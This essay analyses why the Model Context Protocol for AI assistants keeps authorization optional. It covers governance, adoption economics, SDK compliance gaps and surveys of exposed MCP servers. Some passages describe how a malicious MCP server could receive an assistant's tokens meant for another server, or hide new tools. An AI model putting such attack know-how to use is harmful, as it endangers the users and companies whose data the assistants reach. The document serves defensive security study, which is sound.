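The delay has a reasonable explanation. By April there were six separate proposals for new or changed annotations, and accepting them one by one could have left MCP with overlapping labels. The issuer check was also much easier to agree on, because it rested on a finished standard and the only sensible response to a wrong name is for the client to stop. It is far less clear what a host should do when it learns that a result is "sensitive". Still, the annotations missed the July release without any maintainer having to vote against them.

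### What the foundations control

Anthropic's transfer of MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation did not change who votes. The foundation started in December 2025 with three projects: MCP; goose, an agent program from the payments company Block; and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving instructions to coding agents. Its governing board decides on the budget, member recruitment and new projects, while each project keeps control of its technical direction. The board could pay for a security audit of MCP's SDKs, for example, but it couldn't make authorization mandatory.

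The Linux Foundation's influence is mostly legal. MCP belongs to LF Projects, LLC, a company the foundation uses to house open-source projects. Model Context Protocol states that this company's policies govern the trademark and that it must approve any amendment to MCP's governance. That approval is the only outside check the rules place on the lead maintainers, and it doesn't extend to the specification. Contributors keep the copyright in their work but license it under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone copy and modify it. A group of companies could therefore publish a stricter version of MCP without permission, but they would have to follow the trademark policy when naming it and persuade everyone else to use it.

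After the transfer, Soria Parra announced Liguori's appointment and Delimarsky's promotion in one post. In it, Model Context Protocol says the governance model "held up well" through the transfer.

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, before the Agentic AI Foundation existed. Companies hold the seats on its technical steering committee, and after IBM joined in August 2025 there were eight: AWS, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. A2A still had a steering committee in 2026, when it responded to the flaws that Lotfi and colleagues had reported. Google's single seat gave it less formal power over A2A than the lead maintainers have over MCP. But independent researchers and the eight firms' customers have no vote, much as under MCP's arrangement.

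### How the IETF does it

The IETF has no members or company seats. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list and object to a draft. The group's chairs then judge whether there is "rough consensus", which requires the group to address the objections but not to satisfy everyone who made them. A participant who disagrees with the chairs' judgment can appeal to the area director above them, then to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which approves standards, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board.

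The IETF also has rules about what a standard must contain. Every document in its RFC series needs a section on security considerations. RFC 3552, from 2003, tells authors to state which attacks the protocol resists, which it doesn't, and which they have left out of scope and why. BCP 61, the policy Schiller recorded, goes further and requires standards to include strong security that every product implements. It dates to a 1995 meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, at a time when several governments restricted the export of strong encryption. Participants agreed to use the best security available regardless of national policies.

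The template for Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposals has a similar section on security implications, which authors must fill in even if there are none. But under MCP's rules, the core maintainers judge a proposal on whether it has a working prototype, benefits the ecosystem, has community support, and fits the roadmap and design principles. These criteria don't include a minimum level of security. An IETF working group would probably have struggled to publish a protocol like MCP, which doesn't require remote servers to have any way of checking their callers.

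A product can comply with BCP 61 even with the safeguard switched off. Working groups also have some discretion in applying it. For example, the HTTP/2 working group left encryption optional.

OAuth's handling of mix-up attacks shows that the IETF's process is open but slow. Lauber noted in *Mix Up Attacks in MCP* that the attack had been a known risk since 2016. RFC 9207 followed in 2022, as an optional addition for authorization servers. In December 2025, participants in the OAuth working group discussed whether the next version, OAuth 2.1, should make it mandatory. Supporters pointed out that a server only has to return a fixed value, its own name, and that the work would fall on a few experts instead of thousands of app developers. A doctoral researcher who had studied such attacks in commercial products agreed that MCP should require it, but had doubts about requiring it across OAuth.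 Many authorization servers don't publish the document a client would need to check the name. He argued that using a separate return address for each server protects users without waiting for the server's operator to act. He needed no rank or sponsor to raise this, and the group can't properly declare consensus until it has considered the point. The issue was still open when Lauber presented her proposal for MCP.

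The IETF is now working on several parts that MCP needs. MCP's authorization rules assume that a person with a browser is there to approve access. But an agent may run in the cloud while its user is away, or start a second agent that should have less authority than the first. Model Context Protocol reports that the maintainers plan to work on this with the IETF's OAuth group and its WIMSE group, which deals with the identities of running programs rather than people. The maintainers also want to adopt an existing IETF standard called DPoP, which prevents a thief from using a stolen token without a secret key that stays with the client.

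Two other standards bodies have taken up agents in less binding ways. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has had a community group on agent protocols since 2025. Anyone may join, but the reports of community groups are not W3C standards. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used standard for logging in, also has a community group on identity for AI and published a white paper on the subject in October 2025. MCP's core maintainers would still decide whether MCP requires any designs these groups produce.

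### Does founder control make for safer defaults?

Supporters of giving a small group final authority can cite the issuer check, which MCP's maintainers made binding on clients within four months of the proposal, while the OAuth group was still discussing whether to require it. A rule can also take effect quickly because the same people oversee the specification and the official SDKs. But Lauber could move fast partly because people at the IETF had already spent years analysing the attack and agreeing on a remedy.

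One argument against founder control is that those who bear the losses have no vote. If an unprotected file server deletes the company's documents, neither the employee nor her company had a vote on whether the server should have checked its callers. An outside expert can write a proposal and argue for it, as Lauber did, but if the maintainers turn it down, the last appeal is to two people. In Model Context Protocol, these two are expected to explain their reasoning in public, but nobody can overrule them. The same authority tightened a rule in four months and could loosen it as quickly.

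The history of MCP's main default offers only limited support to either side. The lead maintainers have had the power to make authorization mandatory for remote servers since the governance rules took effect in July 2025, but they have left it optional in both revisions since. Concentrated authority has made it easy for them to tighten the rules, but not more likely that they will. The IETF's open process has not done much better on the issuer check, which remains optional in OAuth.

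A vote for outsiders might therefore change less than a rule about what a specification has to contain. BCP 61 requires whoever wants to leave a safeguard out to justify doing so. MCP could add a similar test to its criteria for accepting proposals. The suggestion would not have to come from a lead maintainer, because MCP allows changes to the SEP process through an ordinary SEP. The security engineer could write that proposal herself, though she would still need a sponsor and five votes, and the proposal could still be vetoed.

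## Why do protocol designers choose permissive defaults?

Over four revisions since MCP's launch, its maintainers have kept adding to its authorization rules but have never required servers to use them. Indifference to security is unlikely to be the reason, given how much work they put into those rules. Economists and internet engineers studied choices like this long before AI agents existed, and some of their explanations fit MCP better than others.

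### The cost of slowing down the first adopters

A protocol becomes more valuable to its users as more people adopt it, which economists call a network effect. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) uses this effect to explain why so much software reached the market with poor security. Markets with strong network effects tend to end up with one dominant product, so a company that arrives late can lose the whole market. Anderson argued that it is therefore rational for companies to ship a product now and get it right by the third version.

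A new platform also needs outside developers to write programs for it, and its owner often tries harder to attract them than to attract users. Anderson pointed out that Windows 95 and 98 came with little security. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privileges, which made the controls largely irrelevant. He thought this made commercial sense for Microsoft, because mandatory security "would subtract value" by making developers' work harder.

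MCP's designers need to attract developers who write servers. In a hypothetical example, a simple file server takes a developer three days to write, and a login check adds ten. At launch, only one host can use her server, so having it is worth five days of work to her. She will write it if the check is optional, but not if it is required. Two years later, dozens of hosts can use the server and it is worth 40 days of work to her, so she will write it even if the check is required.

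In an April 2025 interview with the podcast Latent Space, MCP's creators described a chicken-and-egg problem between the features that clients supported and those that server authors wanted to use. They did not want to prescribe which servers people should build, and expected the most useful ones to win out over time. They did not yet have a way for users to tell a safe server from a suspicious one.

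In MLOps Community's *What an Anthropic Engineer Thinks About MCP* (2026), Soria Parra said he tries to release the minimum that he knows he can extend, so that later changes add to the protocol instead of removing things. This makes it easy to add optional features later, since old servers keep working, but hard to add mandatory safeguards. If the maintainers made the check on callers mandatory, every server without one would immediately stop complying with the protocol.

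The historical record partly supports the designers' caution. Thaler and Aboba (2008) drew on eight case studies in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, written for the Internet Architecture Board, which advises the IETF. The protocols that took off filled a real need and benefited early adopters before the rest of the internet joined in. Security did not seem to affect initial success, partly because attackers often ignore a protocol until many people use it. HTTP, for example, started with no way to keep credit card numbers confidential, and security became an issue only after the web had succeeded.

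However, Thaler and Aboba chose their cases to illustrate the factors they had identified. The cases show that a protocol can succeed without good security, but not that good security would have held it back. Thaler and Aboba also found that weak protocols survive becoming popular only if their designers can still repair them. Some early online games attracted many players and then failed because they had too little protection against cheating.

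### When someone else bears the harm

Network effects explain why a designer hesitates to burden server authors, but not why so few authors would take on the burden voluntarily. Anderson's explanation was that the person who could protect a system is often not the one who suffers when it fails.

Anderson's best example is fraud at cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. He also cited the economist Hal Varian's observation that people who would happily pay $100 for software to protect their own computers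 would hardly pay $1 to stop those computers being used to attack Amazon.

Whether this applies to the company's file server depends on who wrote it. If one of the company's engineers did, his employer bears the loss when a stranger deletes its documents, and he will probably hear about it. A volunteer who wrote the server and published it for free may not be affected by the loss at all.

Customers could reward careful authors by choosing their servers, but only if they could tell which authors were careful. Anderson compared security products to a used-car market in which half the cars are worth $3,000, half are worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers won't pay $3,000 for a car that may be worth $1,000, so the owners of good cars have little reason to sell. Likewise, an employee who connects her assistant to two file servers may see the same tools in both, even if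 only one limits what each caller may do.

### How adoption tips

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, combined network effects and private costs in one model. Each user adopts a safeguard once its benefit, which grows as others adopt it, exceeds its cost.

A simplified version works for server authors. Let *b* be what an author gains from checking callers regardless of what others do, for instance by protecting her own files. Let *n* be the further gain if all servers had the check, and let *x* be the share that have it now. This further gain exists because once most servers require a login, most clients can handle one and customers begin to expect it. If the check costs *c*, she adopts it when

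*b* + *nx* > *c*

which means that adoption has to pass a threshold of (*c* − *b*) / *n* before she joins in. Ozment and Schechter draw the benefit as a curve that flattens as adoption grows, but a straight line keeps the arithmetic simple.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that adopting the check takes each of 100 authors 10 days of work. Twenty of them handle medical or payment records and would each gain 11 days even if no one else adopted it, so they adopt it unprompted. The other 80 run ordinary servers. Each would gain 4 days from adopting it alone, plus up to 12 more as the share of authors using it rises, so they break even when that share reaches (10 − 4) / 12, or 50%. With only 20% on board, each of the 80 would gain 4 + 12 × 0.2 = 6.4 days, so adoption stops there. If all 100 adopted the check, each ordinary author would gain 16 days for 10 days of work.

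The calculation leaves out harm to other people. Suppose each ordinary server without a check exposes its users to expected losses worth 9 days of work. Counting those losses, the check is worth 15.4 days even at 20% adoption, well above what the server's author gives up to add it, but she has no reason to count them. If she had to compensate her users, her own benefit would rise to 13 days even if nobody else adopted the check, which is enough for her to adopt it.

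The table shows what several interventions would do to the 80 ordinary authors, leaving harm to others aside.

| Intervention | Effect on an ordinary author | Adoption needed before she joins | Result, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The check costs 10 days | 50% | Stuck at 20% |
| The SDK turns the check on, but she does all the set-up | Turning it off takes 1 day, so keeping it costs 9 days more | 42% | She turns it off |
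| The SDK turns the check on and does 3 days of the set-up | Keeping it costs 6 days more than turning it off | 17% | Everyone adopts |
| Subsidy: a free login service saves her 5 days | The check costs 5 days | 8% | Everyone adopts |
| Mandate for all, with a penalty worth 7 days | Skipping the check costs 7 days | None | Everyone adopts |
| Mandate for 31 of the 80 | The check still costs the other 49 authors 10 days | 50% | Adoption reaches 51%, and the 49 follow |

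A default alone achieves little here, because these authors weigh every trade-off and turning off a setting takes little effort. Real developers often leave settings alone, so a default would probably influence more of them than the table shows. But an author who finds the set-up too hard might also give up on the server. The success of a restrictive default therefore depends largely on how much of the set-up the SDK handles.

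The last intervention could easily fail. If the mandate covered only 20 of the 80, adoption would reach 40%, the check would be worth 8.8 days to the remaining authors, and they would still skip it. Ozment and Schechter thought something similar had happened on the web by 2006, when card companies required online shops to use encryption but most other sites had not adopted it.

Ozment and Schechter also describe an extra obstacle for safeguards that check identity. If a recipient accepts messages without proof of who sent them, checking the rest does little good, because a forger will leave the proof out. If the recipient rejects them, he loses contact with every honest sender who has not adopted the scheme. An MCP server that demands a token likewise turns away clients that can't obtain one. Suppose an ordinary author would lose 8 days' worth of callers when no client can log in, and proportionally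 less as clients catch up with servers. Her threshold then rises from 50% to 70%.

### From the laptop to the internet

Network effects and misplaced costs could affect almost any protocol, but MCP's history suggests a more specific reason for its defaults. In the Stack Overflow podcast interview *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP* (2026), Soria Parra explained that the first version worked only with servers on the user's own computer, where a login would have protected very little.

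Thaler and Aboba call a protocol "wildly successful" when it spreads far beyond its original purpose or scale. They warn that design decisions that suited the original purpose may not suit the new one. The same thing can happen to a single server. The NSA describes a trivial weather server that a developer sets up without restrictions and someone later repurposes to handle sensitive data about people or assets at a location.

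Adding a login for remote servers was also harder than it might seem. According to Soria Parra, OAuth is mostly designed for parties that know each other in advance, whereas MCP is supposed to let any client connect to any server. He said the team had to extend OAuth to support this, and that OAuth is the main reason MCP can be difficult to implement. In terms of the adoption model, the check took a lot of work to implement just when remote servers were becoming common.

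The original setting explains the permissive defaults at launch better than the later ones. By March 2025 the maintainers knew that servers were moving onto the internet, and they could have made their new authorization rules mandatory for remote servers without affecting programs that ran on a laptop.

Soria Parra's account of gateways suggests one reason to leave the rule flexible. Many companies check callers once, at a gateway, then pass the requests on to servers that are much easier to write because they need no login of their own. If every server reached over HTTP had to run its own check, those companies would have to repeat the work for each server. The maintainers could still have required a check at whichever point faces the internet, with an exception for servers that offer only public information.

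The maintainers did abandon another assumption from the laptop era, that MCP would keep a session open between client and server. Soria Parra told MLOps Community that his team tried to preserve this when it moved the protocol to HTTP. Companies that ran thousands of servers found it painful, because a request that reached a different machine had lost its session. The July 2026 revision removed these sessions, which Soria Parra called probably the biggest change the team had ever made to the protocol.

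He named Microsoft, Google and Anthropic among the large operators affected, and engineers from all three help steer MCP. These companies bore the burden of the old sessions themselves, while much of the harm from an unprotected server falls on its users. One comparison isn't conclusive, especially since the same revision also tightened the login rules, but it fits Anderson's account of incentives better than the idea that MCP's maintainers never revisited their early choices.

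### Accepting whatever arrives

Internet engineers also have a long tradition of writing tolerant software. The 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol, which carries almost all internet traffic, advised developers to make their software "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving behavior", which became known as the robustness principle. The specification was meant to be explicit, but developers were still expected to interpret some passages differently, and tolerant software could keep working when they did.

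Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, criticised part of this tradition on behalf of the Internet Architecture Board. They agreed that software should withstand bugs and attacks, but objected to accepting input that the specification does not cover. If a developer's program sends faulty messages and everyone accepts them, she may never learn of the fault. Other developers then have to accommodate it, and it eventually becomes an unwritten part of the protocol.

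One example comes from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. Some widely used servers closed the connection whenever a client's opening message ended with an empty extension, although the rules allowed extensions in any order. Client developers had to know about the bug and arrange their messages to avoid it.

Thomson and Schinazi concluded that protocols tend to settle at one of two stable points. If most software enforces the rules, a developer whose new software breaks one can't connect, so he notices at once and fixes the problem. But a developer who enforces the rules when most software is lenient can't connect to much of what already exists, so he becomes lenient too. The maker of an MCP host would face this second situation if most servers didn't require a login and she refused to connect to them. Her users would probably think her product was broken.

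The tradition of tolerance is a weak explanation for MCP's main default, though. If authorization is optional, a request without a token isn't faulty, so a server that answers it isn't tolerating an error. The maintainers also set strict rules elsewhere, such as requiring every request to carry the protocol version.

Tolerance explains more about the gap in Lauber's check on the authorization server's name, because a client that always required the name would have locked out users of servers that don't send it.

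Thomson and Schinazi recommended strictness from the start, because the habits of early software influence everything that comes later. They wrote that HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's protocol, had improved security in practice by defining a specific error for connections with inadequate security. Strictness requires software that people can update, and enough strict software that newcomers are likely to encounter it. Excluding too many participants can also split a protocol's community. The board approved the document by a broad but not unanimous margin, and some IETF participants questioned whether the advice applied in every situation.

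MCP meets the first of these conditions better than most protocols. Soria Parra contrasted it with a telecommunications standard built into a box that might sit in northern Sweden for ten years. He said people who work with AI expect rapid change and use AI models to keep up. He also said the SDKs' popularity gives the maintainers leverage they lacked a year earlier. MCP's designers therefore have less reason than most to tolerate old behaviour for long.

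### SSH, a strict protocol that spread

The success of SSH (Secure Shell) suggests that strict security doesn't always put people off. SSH lets someone log in to a distant computer over an encrypted connection. Older tools for this, such as telnet, sent passwords in a form that anyone on the network could read. According to ASIS's *Five SSH Facts* (2017), Tatu Ylönen created SSH in 1995 after discovering that someone had used a password sniffer, a program that captures passwords in transit, on his Finnish university's network.

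SSH had about 20,000 users by the end of that year and an estimated two million by the end of 2000, according to *How and Why More Secure Technologies Succeed in Legacy Markets* (Rosasco and Larochelle, 2003). By 2003, security guides recommended removing telnet altogether.

SSH encrypts every connection, so nobody has to remember to turn encryption on. Financial Cryptography's *H3* (2007) made this approach a general rule for protocols: "There is only one mode, and it is secure." The post blamed optional security for the failure of encrypted email in programs such as Thunderbird. Users had to turn encryption on, and so few did that developers got no useful feedback from the market.

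However, SSH benefited from a weak network effect, since most people logged in to only a few machines and needed SSH only on those. An organisation could switch by itself and get almost the full benefit immediately. Ozment and Schechter compare this with the fax machine, which companies first bought to connect their own offices. In the adoption model, *b* was large enough that *n* hardly mattered.

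The people who installed SSH also had much to lose without it. With one stolen password, an intruder could often take over a whole machine, and the administrator would have to clean up. Thaler and Aboba note that the alternatives required more infrastructure, possibly run by people who would gain nothing from it. A contributor to the Cryptography mailing list thread *Why are some protocols hard to deploy?* recalled that an administrator who controlled a server could have SSH running in minutes without anyone else's cooperation.

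Users gave up little by switching to SSH. Its commands worked much like the ones they replaced, and free versions were available for many operating systems. SSH was even easier for people who ran graphical programs on a distant machine, because it set up the display automatically, while the older tools needed manual adjustment each time. SSH also avoided the used-car problem, because its advantage was unusually easy to explain to a manager. Unlike telnet, it didn't expose passwords on the network.

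Secure file transfer is a useful comparison because it addressed the same threat at the same time and came with the same software. FTP, the usual way of transferring files, also sent readable passwords, yet by 2003 the secure alternatives had not displaced it. Rosasco and Larochelle found that the alternatives offered no attractive new feature, came in several incompatible versions and had few graphical clients. A stolen FTP password also usually hurt only its owner, so administrators had less reason to act. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most, but it suggests that better security alone was not enough to make people switch.

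SSH was also lenient about a client's first connection to a server, when the client has no independent way to confirm that the server is genuine. The client shows the user a fingerprint, a short code derived from the server's key, and remembers the key if the user accepts it. Experts criticised this "leap of faith", but it spared administrators from setting up a central authority. A blogger at nohats.ca objected to treating SSH as a model, arguing that its users tend to own both ends of the connection and seldom check fingerprints.

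The alternative to that leap of faith is to involve third parties, which can be very slow. A contributor to the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2005) contrasted SSH, which needs only the two ends to cooperate, with DNSSEC, a scheme for signing domain name records that also depends on the operators of higher-level domains. Misell, Steurer and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals* that DNSSEC was over 30 years old and still not widely used.

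Some MCP servers have the same advantages as SSH. A company that runs a file server for its employees' assistants, for example, controls both the server and the assistants, and it bears the loss if a stranger deletes its documents. An SDK could generate a secret key when an engineer sets up such a server, and refuse any caller without it. The engineer would copy the key into the company's assistants once and wouldn't have to deal with OAuth. MCP's rules treat this kind of server the same as a public one, whose author can't hand out keys in advance because the server has to accept assistants the author has never heard of.

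## What do developers do when a safeguard is optional?

Many developers leave out optional safeguards. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live MCP servers on the public internet, 40.55% of which offered their tools to anyone who connected. The adoption model predicts something like this, but optional wording is only part of the explanation. The makers of MCP's official SDKs have also left out the specification's mandatory rules, at about the same rate as optional ones.

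### How much of the specification is optional?

*Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) sorts the 275 clauses of MCP's June 2025 revision by how firmly they bind developers.

| Kind of clause | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MUST, with no condition | 59 | 21.5% |
| MUST, but only in some circumstances | 78 | 28.4% |
| SHOULD, MAY and other weaker wording | 138 | 50.2% |

The paper counts a conditional requirement as optional because a developer can avoid it by not building the feature it applies to. For example, a developer whose file server runs only on an employee's laptop never has to follow the rules for HTTP. By this count, 216 clauses (78.5%) are optional, and the remaining 21.5% bind every implementation.

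The percentages in the table are correct, but Yang and colleagues mix up two of them in their text. They write that 49.8% of the clauses would be optional if every MUST counted as mandatory, when 49.8% is the share that would be mandatory.

Between 21.5% and 49.8% of the clauses bind any real product, depending on what the developer builds. A developer who builds a remote file server can't avoid the rules for HTTP, so they bind her as firmly as an unconditional MUST, but she can still avoid the rules for authorization. The count gives every clause equal weight, whether it concerns access tokens or the format of a message.

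### What the official SDKs leave out

Yang and colleagues then compared all 275 clauses with the code of MCP's ten official SDKs, each for a different programming language. For each clause, their software picked out the functions that seemed relevant and the conditions under which they ran, and a language model judged whether the code implemented the clause. The model flagged 1,270 omissions in 2,750 comparisons. The Python, TypeScript and Go SDKs each omitted between 80 and 93 clauses, while the PHP SDK omitted more than 200.

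The researchers concluded that SDK developers tend to follow the mandatory rules and often ignore the optional ones, since 995 of the omissions concerned optional clauses. (They print this total as 1,015, but the column adds up to 995.) However, most of the clauses were optional to begin with. Their own counts give these rates:

| Kind of clause | Comparisons across ten SDKs | Omissions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
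| Unconditional MUST | 590 | 275 | 47% |
| All others | 2,160 | 995 | 46% |

In these data, SDK developers were no more likely to implement a clause because it was mandatory.

The comparison is rough. Human experts checked 400 of the judgments and found that 14% of the flagged omissions were false alarms (35% for the Python SDK) and that 13.5% of the clauses that had passed were missing. These errors roughly cancel out in the total, but they may not be spread evenly between mandatory and optional clauses. Some mandatory clauses may also be the responsibility of the application built on an SDK, not the SDK itself.

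It is also hard to tell how many of the omissions are dangerous. Yang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether an attacker could exploit each one, and it classified 1,265 of the 1,270 as exploitable, so this barely separated serious omissions from harmless ones. The maintainers' reactions are better evidence. The researchers submitted 26 reports, 20 of them about the Python SDK. Maintainers acknowledged 20 of the 26 and gave five high priority.

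One of those five concerned access tokens. MCP forbids a client from sending a server any token that wasn't issued by that server's own authorization server. The Python SDK's client checked only that it had an unexpired token, so an assistant built on it might have sent the malicious travel server a token meant for the company's files.

Another omission involved notices about changes to a server's tools. A server that has said it will announce such changes SHOULD notify its clients when they happen. The TypeScript SDK sent this notice automatically. The Python SDK had a function for sending it but did not call it when a developer added a tool. This omission probably matters more for honest developers, although Yang and colleagues present it as an opening for malicious servers. A malicious developer could suppress the notice whatever the SDK did, but an honest one might add `delete_file` to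 the file server and assume that the SDK would notify clients, when in fact they would receive no notice.

In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the Python and TypeScript SDKs against the November 2025 revision of the specification. They found 13 gaps in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript SDK, including seven that occurred in both. For most gaps, they sent the SDK a message that the specification forbids and confirmed that the SDK let it through.

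Most of these gaps look minor. Twenty-one of the 32 involved data formats, such as an SDK accepting invalid web addresses in a field reserved for them. Only one gap, in the TypeScript SDK, involved a mandatory authorization rule.

The work of Sun and colleagues is also a reason to be careful with the larger counts from Yang and colleagues. Sun's team used a language model to look for missing checks on how programs behave, and it flagged 39 candidates. Closer inspection ruled out all but five, often because the check existed elsewhere in the code. However, the two teams counted slightly different things. An SDK that lacks a recommended feature fails the test Yang's team used, even if it accepts nothing forbidden.

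Both SDKs had passed all 42 applicable checks in MCP's official test suite, which exposed none of the 32 gaps. The suite mostly sends valid messages to a running server and examines the replies, so it can't show that an SDK accepts invalid ones. Some of the tests that now accompany new proposals would have to break the protocol's rules on purpose to catch gaps like these.

Server developers inherit some of these gaps. Sun and colleagues tried malformed web addresses on 32 public servers built in TypeScript, including some from Google and Microsoft. All 32 accepted them in the part of the opening message where a client describes itself. The servers were stricter when the bad address was in a request for a document. Of the 21 that handled such requests, 15 rejected the address, five looked for the document and reported that it didn't exist, and one accepted the address. Developers seem to add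 their own checks where an input makes the server do something, and to rely on the SDK elsewhere.

### How many servers answer anyone?

Zhou and colleagues collected 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected machines. They sent each address MCP's opening message and kept the 7,973 that replied as an MCP server should. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

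Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 required no login, 2,428 used OAuth, and 2,312 used a fixed token or API key. The survey probably missed many servers behind company firewalls or on private networks. It therefore covers the servers that strangers can reach, where a missing login matters most, but can't show how common logins are across all MCP servers.

Padilla (2026) reported in *Exposed by Design* that 380 of the 414 servers he audited, or 91.8%, had no OAuth. A server without OAuth can still keep strangers out by requiring an API key, so this figure doesn't show how many servers are open to anyone. Padilla makes this distinction in his results but calls the 91.8% "unauthenticated" in his discussion.

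| Measure | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 5,545 of 7,973 (69.5%) | 380 of 414 (91.8%) |
| No login of any kind | 3,233 of 7,973 (40.6%) | 106 of 464 (22.8%) |

Padilla found a larger share of servers without OAuth but a smaller share with no login at all. His selection of servers explains much of the first difference. He excluded any server that demanded a login at first contact, as servers that follow MCP's OAuth rules do. This removed many of the best-protected servers and inflated the 91.8%.

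The second difference is harder to explain. Padilla's 106 servers come from the third of four scans he made in July 2026. He counted a server as open only if it required no credentials when a client called a tool directly. Zhou and colleagues judged servers by how they handled the opening exchange, and some servers may list their tools for anyone but require a key to run one. The two samples also came from different sources. Padilla drew on eleven, including software registries and MCP server directories, so his sample probably contains more servers that someone meant to publish.

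The server population also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers in Padilla's third scan, 193 were gone three days later. Neither percentage is therefore a stable property of MCP, but in both surveys a substantial minority of reachable servers let anyone in.

### Does an open server need a login?

A server that offers public information, such as bus timetables, doesn't need a login. Some of the open servers in these surveys must be of this kind, so not all of them are mistakes. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of open servers, but did not report its size. Most were tests or demonstrations and did not appear to hold sensitive data.

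One of them, however, was a company's customer-records system. Its owner had meant it for internal use but had not set up a login, so anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

Neither survey directly measured what share of open servers offered sensitive actions. The closest figure comes from Padilla's third scan, in which he rated 41 of the 464 servers critical, which he describes as letting a caller run commands on the machine without a login. If all 41 were among the 106 open servers, about 39% of open servers allowed this. But his scanner rated servers partly by the names and descriptions of their tools, so a command tool in a sealed test environment might look as dangerous as one on a company's main server.

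Padilla also counted 687 tools of this type across the 640 servers he found in all four scans. One server can offer many such tools, so we can't work out from this count how many servers were at risk. He worked alone with software he wrote, and he hasn't yet measured how often its individual tests are wrong.

The dangerous servers seem to last longer than the rest, which suggests they aren't just brief experiments. Three days after the third scan, nine of the 41 critical servers (22%) had disappeared, compared with 42% of all the servers in that scan.

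Even a server that only reads data can expose more than its author intended. The customer-records server caused harm just by answering queries. Padilla found a document-search tool that could return more than the search should have allowed, and a web-page-fetching tool that could be used to reach the private network of the company hosting it. An author who skips the login has to be sure that everything the tools can reach is public and will stay public.

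A restrictive default would still allow the bus timetables to be served without authentication. The server's developer would turn the check off once, in the settings, and anyone reviewing the server could see that she had done so on purpose. Padilla recommends that MCP keep authentication on unless someone explicitly disables it. Under that default, the developer of the customer-records server would have had to turn authentication off deliberately to expose the records.

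### When developers do add a login

Developers who add OAuth often leave out parts of it. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. The three most common were:

- On 114 servers, anyone could register a client and have logins returned to any web address they liked.
- On 81, the authorization server would accept a login without the hash that ties the temporary code to the client that asked for it, or would accept a weaker substitute.
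- On 72, the approval page did not show the user where the result of the login would go.

They report 325 flaws in total, although their counts for the nine types of flaw add up to 335.

These 119 servers are not a representative sample of the 2,428 that used OAuth. The researchers considered only the 1,118 that advertised automatic registration, to avoid registering with each server by hand. They then removed duplicates, servers that needed no login, and servers they couldn't test, including 316 with strict company access controls. Better-protected servers were therefore more likely to be excluded. Every server in the sample also offered automatic registration, so it is unsurprising that flaws in it were so common.

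The most common flaw is closely related to the purpose of automatic registration, because a server that accepts unknown clients usually has to accept unfamiliar return addresses too. An attacker would still need to trick an employee into approving a login, but the employee has little chance of noticing anything wrong if the approval page doesn't show where the login leads.

The missing hash is harder to excuse, because an assistant on the employee's laptop can't safely store a long-term secret and relies mainly on the hash for protection if someone intercepts the code. Zhou and colleagues' reports to the affected companies led to nine entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and seven of them concerned automatic registration.

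Zhou and colleagues suggest that many developers built only as much of the login as they needed to get clients connected. This would be an easy mistake to make. A developer who tests her server with an ordinary client can log in and get her files even if the server never checks the hash, because the client always sends the right one. She would discover the omission only by trying a login that should fail.

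The researchers want MCP to require the hash check and limits on return addresses for authorization servers. SDK developers often omitted mandatory clauses, so this change would probably help most if the official test suite also included logins that a server must refuse.

### What happened when MongoDB changed its default

MCP's maintainers haven't tried a stricter default, so the surveys of MCP servers can't show what one would achieve. The makers of the database MongoDB did switch to one. Early versions of MongoDB accepted connections from any network and did not require a password. A developer named Roman Shtylman complained about this in February 2012, and according to Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid!*, MongoDB's makers took a little more than two years to change the settings.

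From version 2.6, MongoDB's official packages for the main families of Linux set the database to accept connections only from its own machine by default. Version 3.6, which MongoDB (2017) announced in November, extended this default to every copy. Administrators had to change a setting to open the database to other machines.

Several groups counted exposed databases before the second stage. *SoK* (2016), a review of protocol design, reports more than 40,000 unprotected MongoDB databases in February 2015. Shodan found nearly 30,000 that July. In January 2017, criminals carried out a wave of attacks in which they wiped databases and demanded payment. Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) reported about 56,000 MongoDB servers on the internet that month, half of them held for ransom. SecurityWeek puts the number hijacked in these attacks at more than 33,000.

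Morag (2026), in *MongoDB Ransom Isn’t Back*, used Shodan to find more than 200,000 MongoDB servers, of which 3,100 were open without restrictions. That was roughly nine-tenths fewer open databases than in 2015, and their share of the servers found had fallen from at least half in January 2017 to about 1.5%.

The new default probably explains some of the improvement, but these counts can't show how much. The ransom attacks must have frightened many administrators into adding passwords, and they put some exposed databases out of use. MongoDB also rewrote its security instructions after the February 2015 count. The researchers used different methods, and none of them tracked a similar database that kept its old default over the same years, though such databases existed. *NoSQL Breakdown*, a 2020 study of MongoDB and similar products, reports that most offered access controls but let anyone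 in by default.

The first stage of the change had little visible effect at the time. In December 2015, Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* reported at least 35,000 open databases, over 5,000 more than in July. The most common version was 3.0.7, which had the safer default in its official packages. Shodan suggested that administrators were changing the setting, or keeping their old configuration files when they upgraded.

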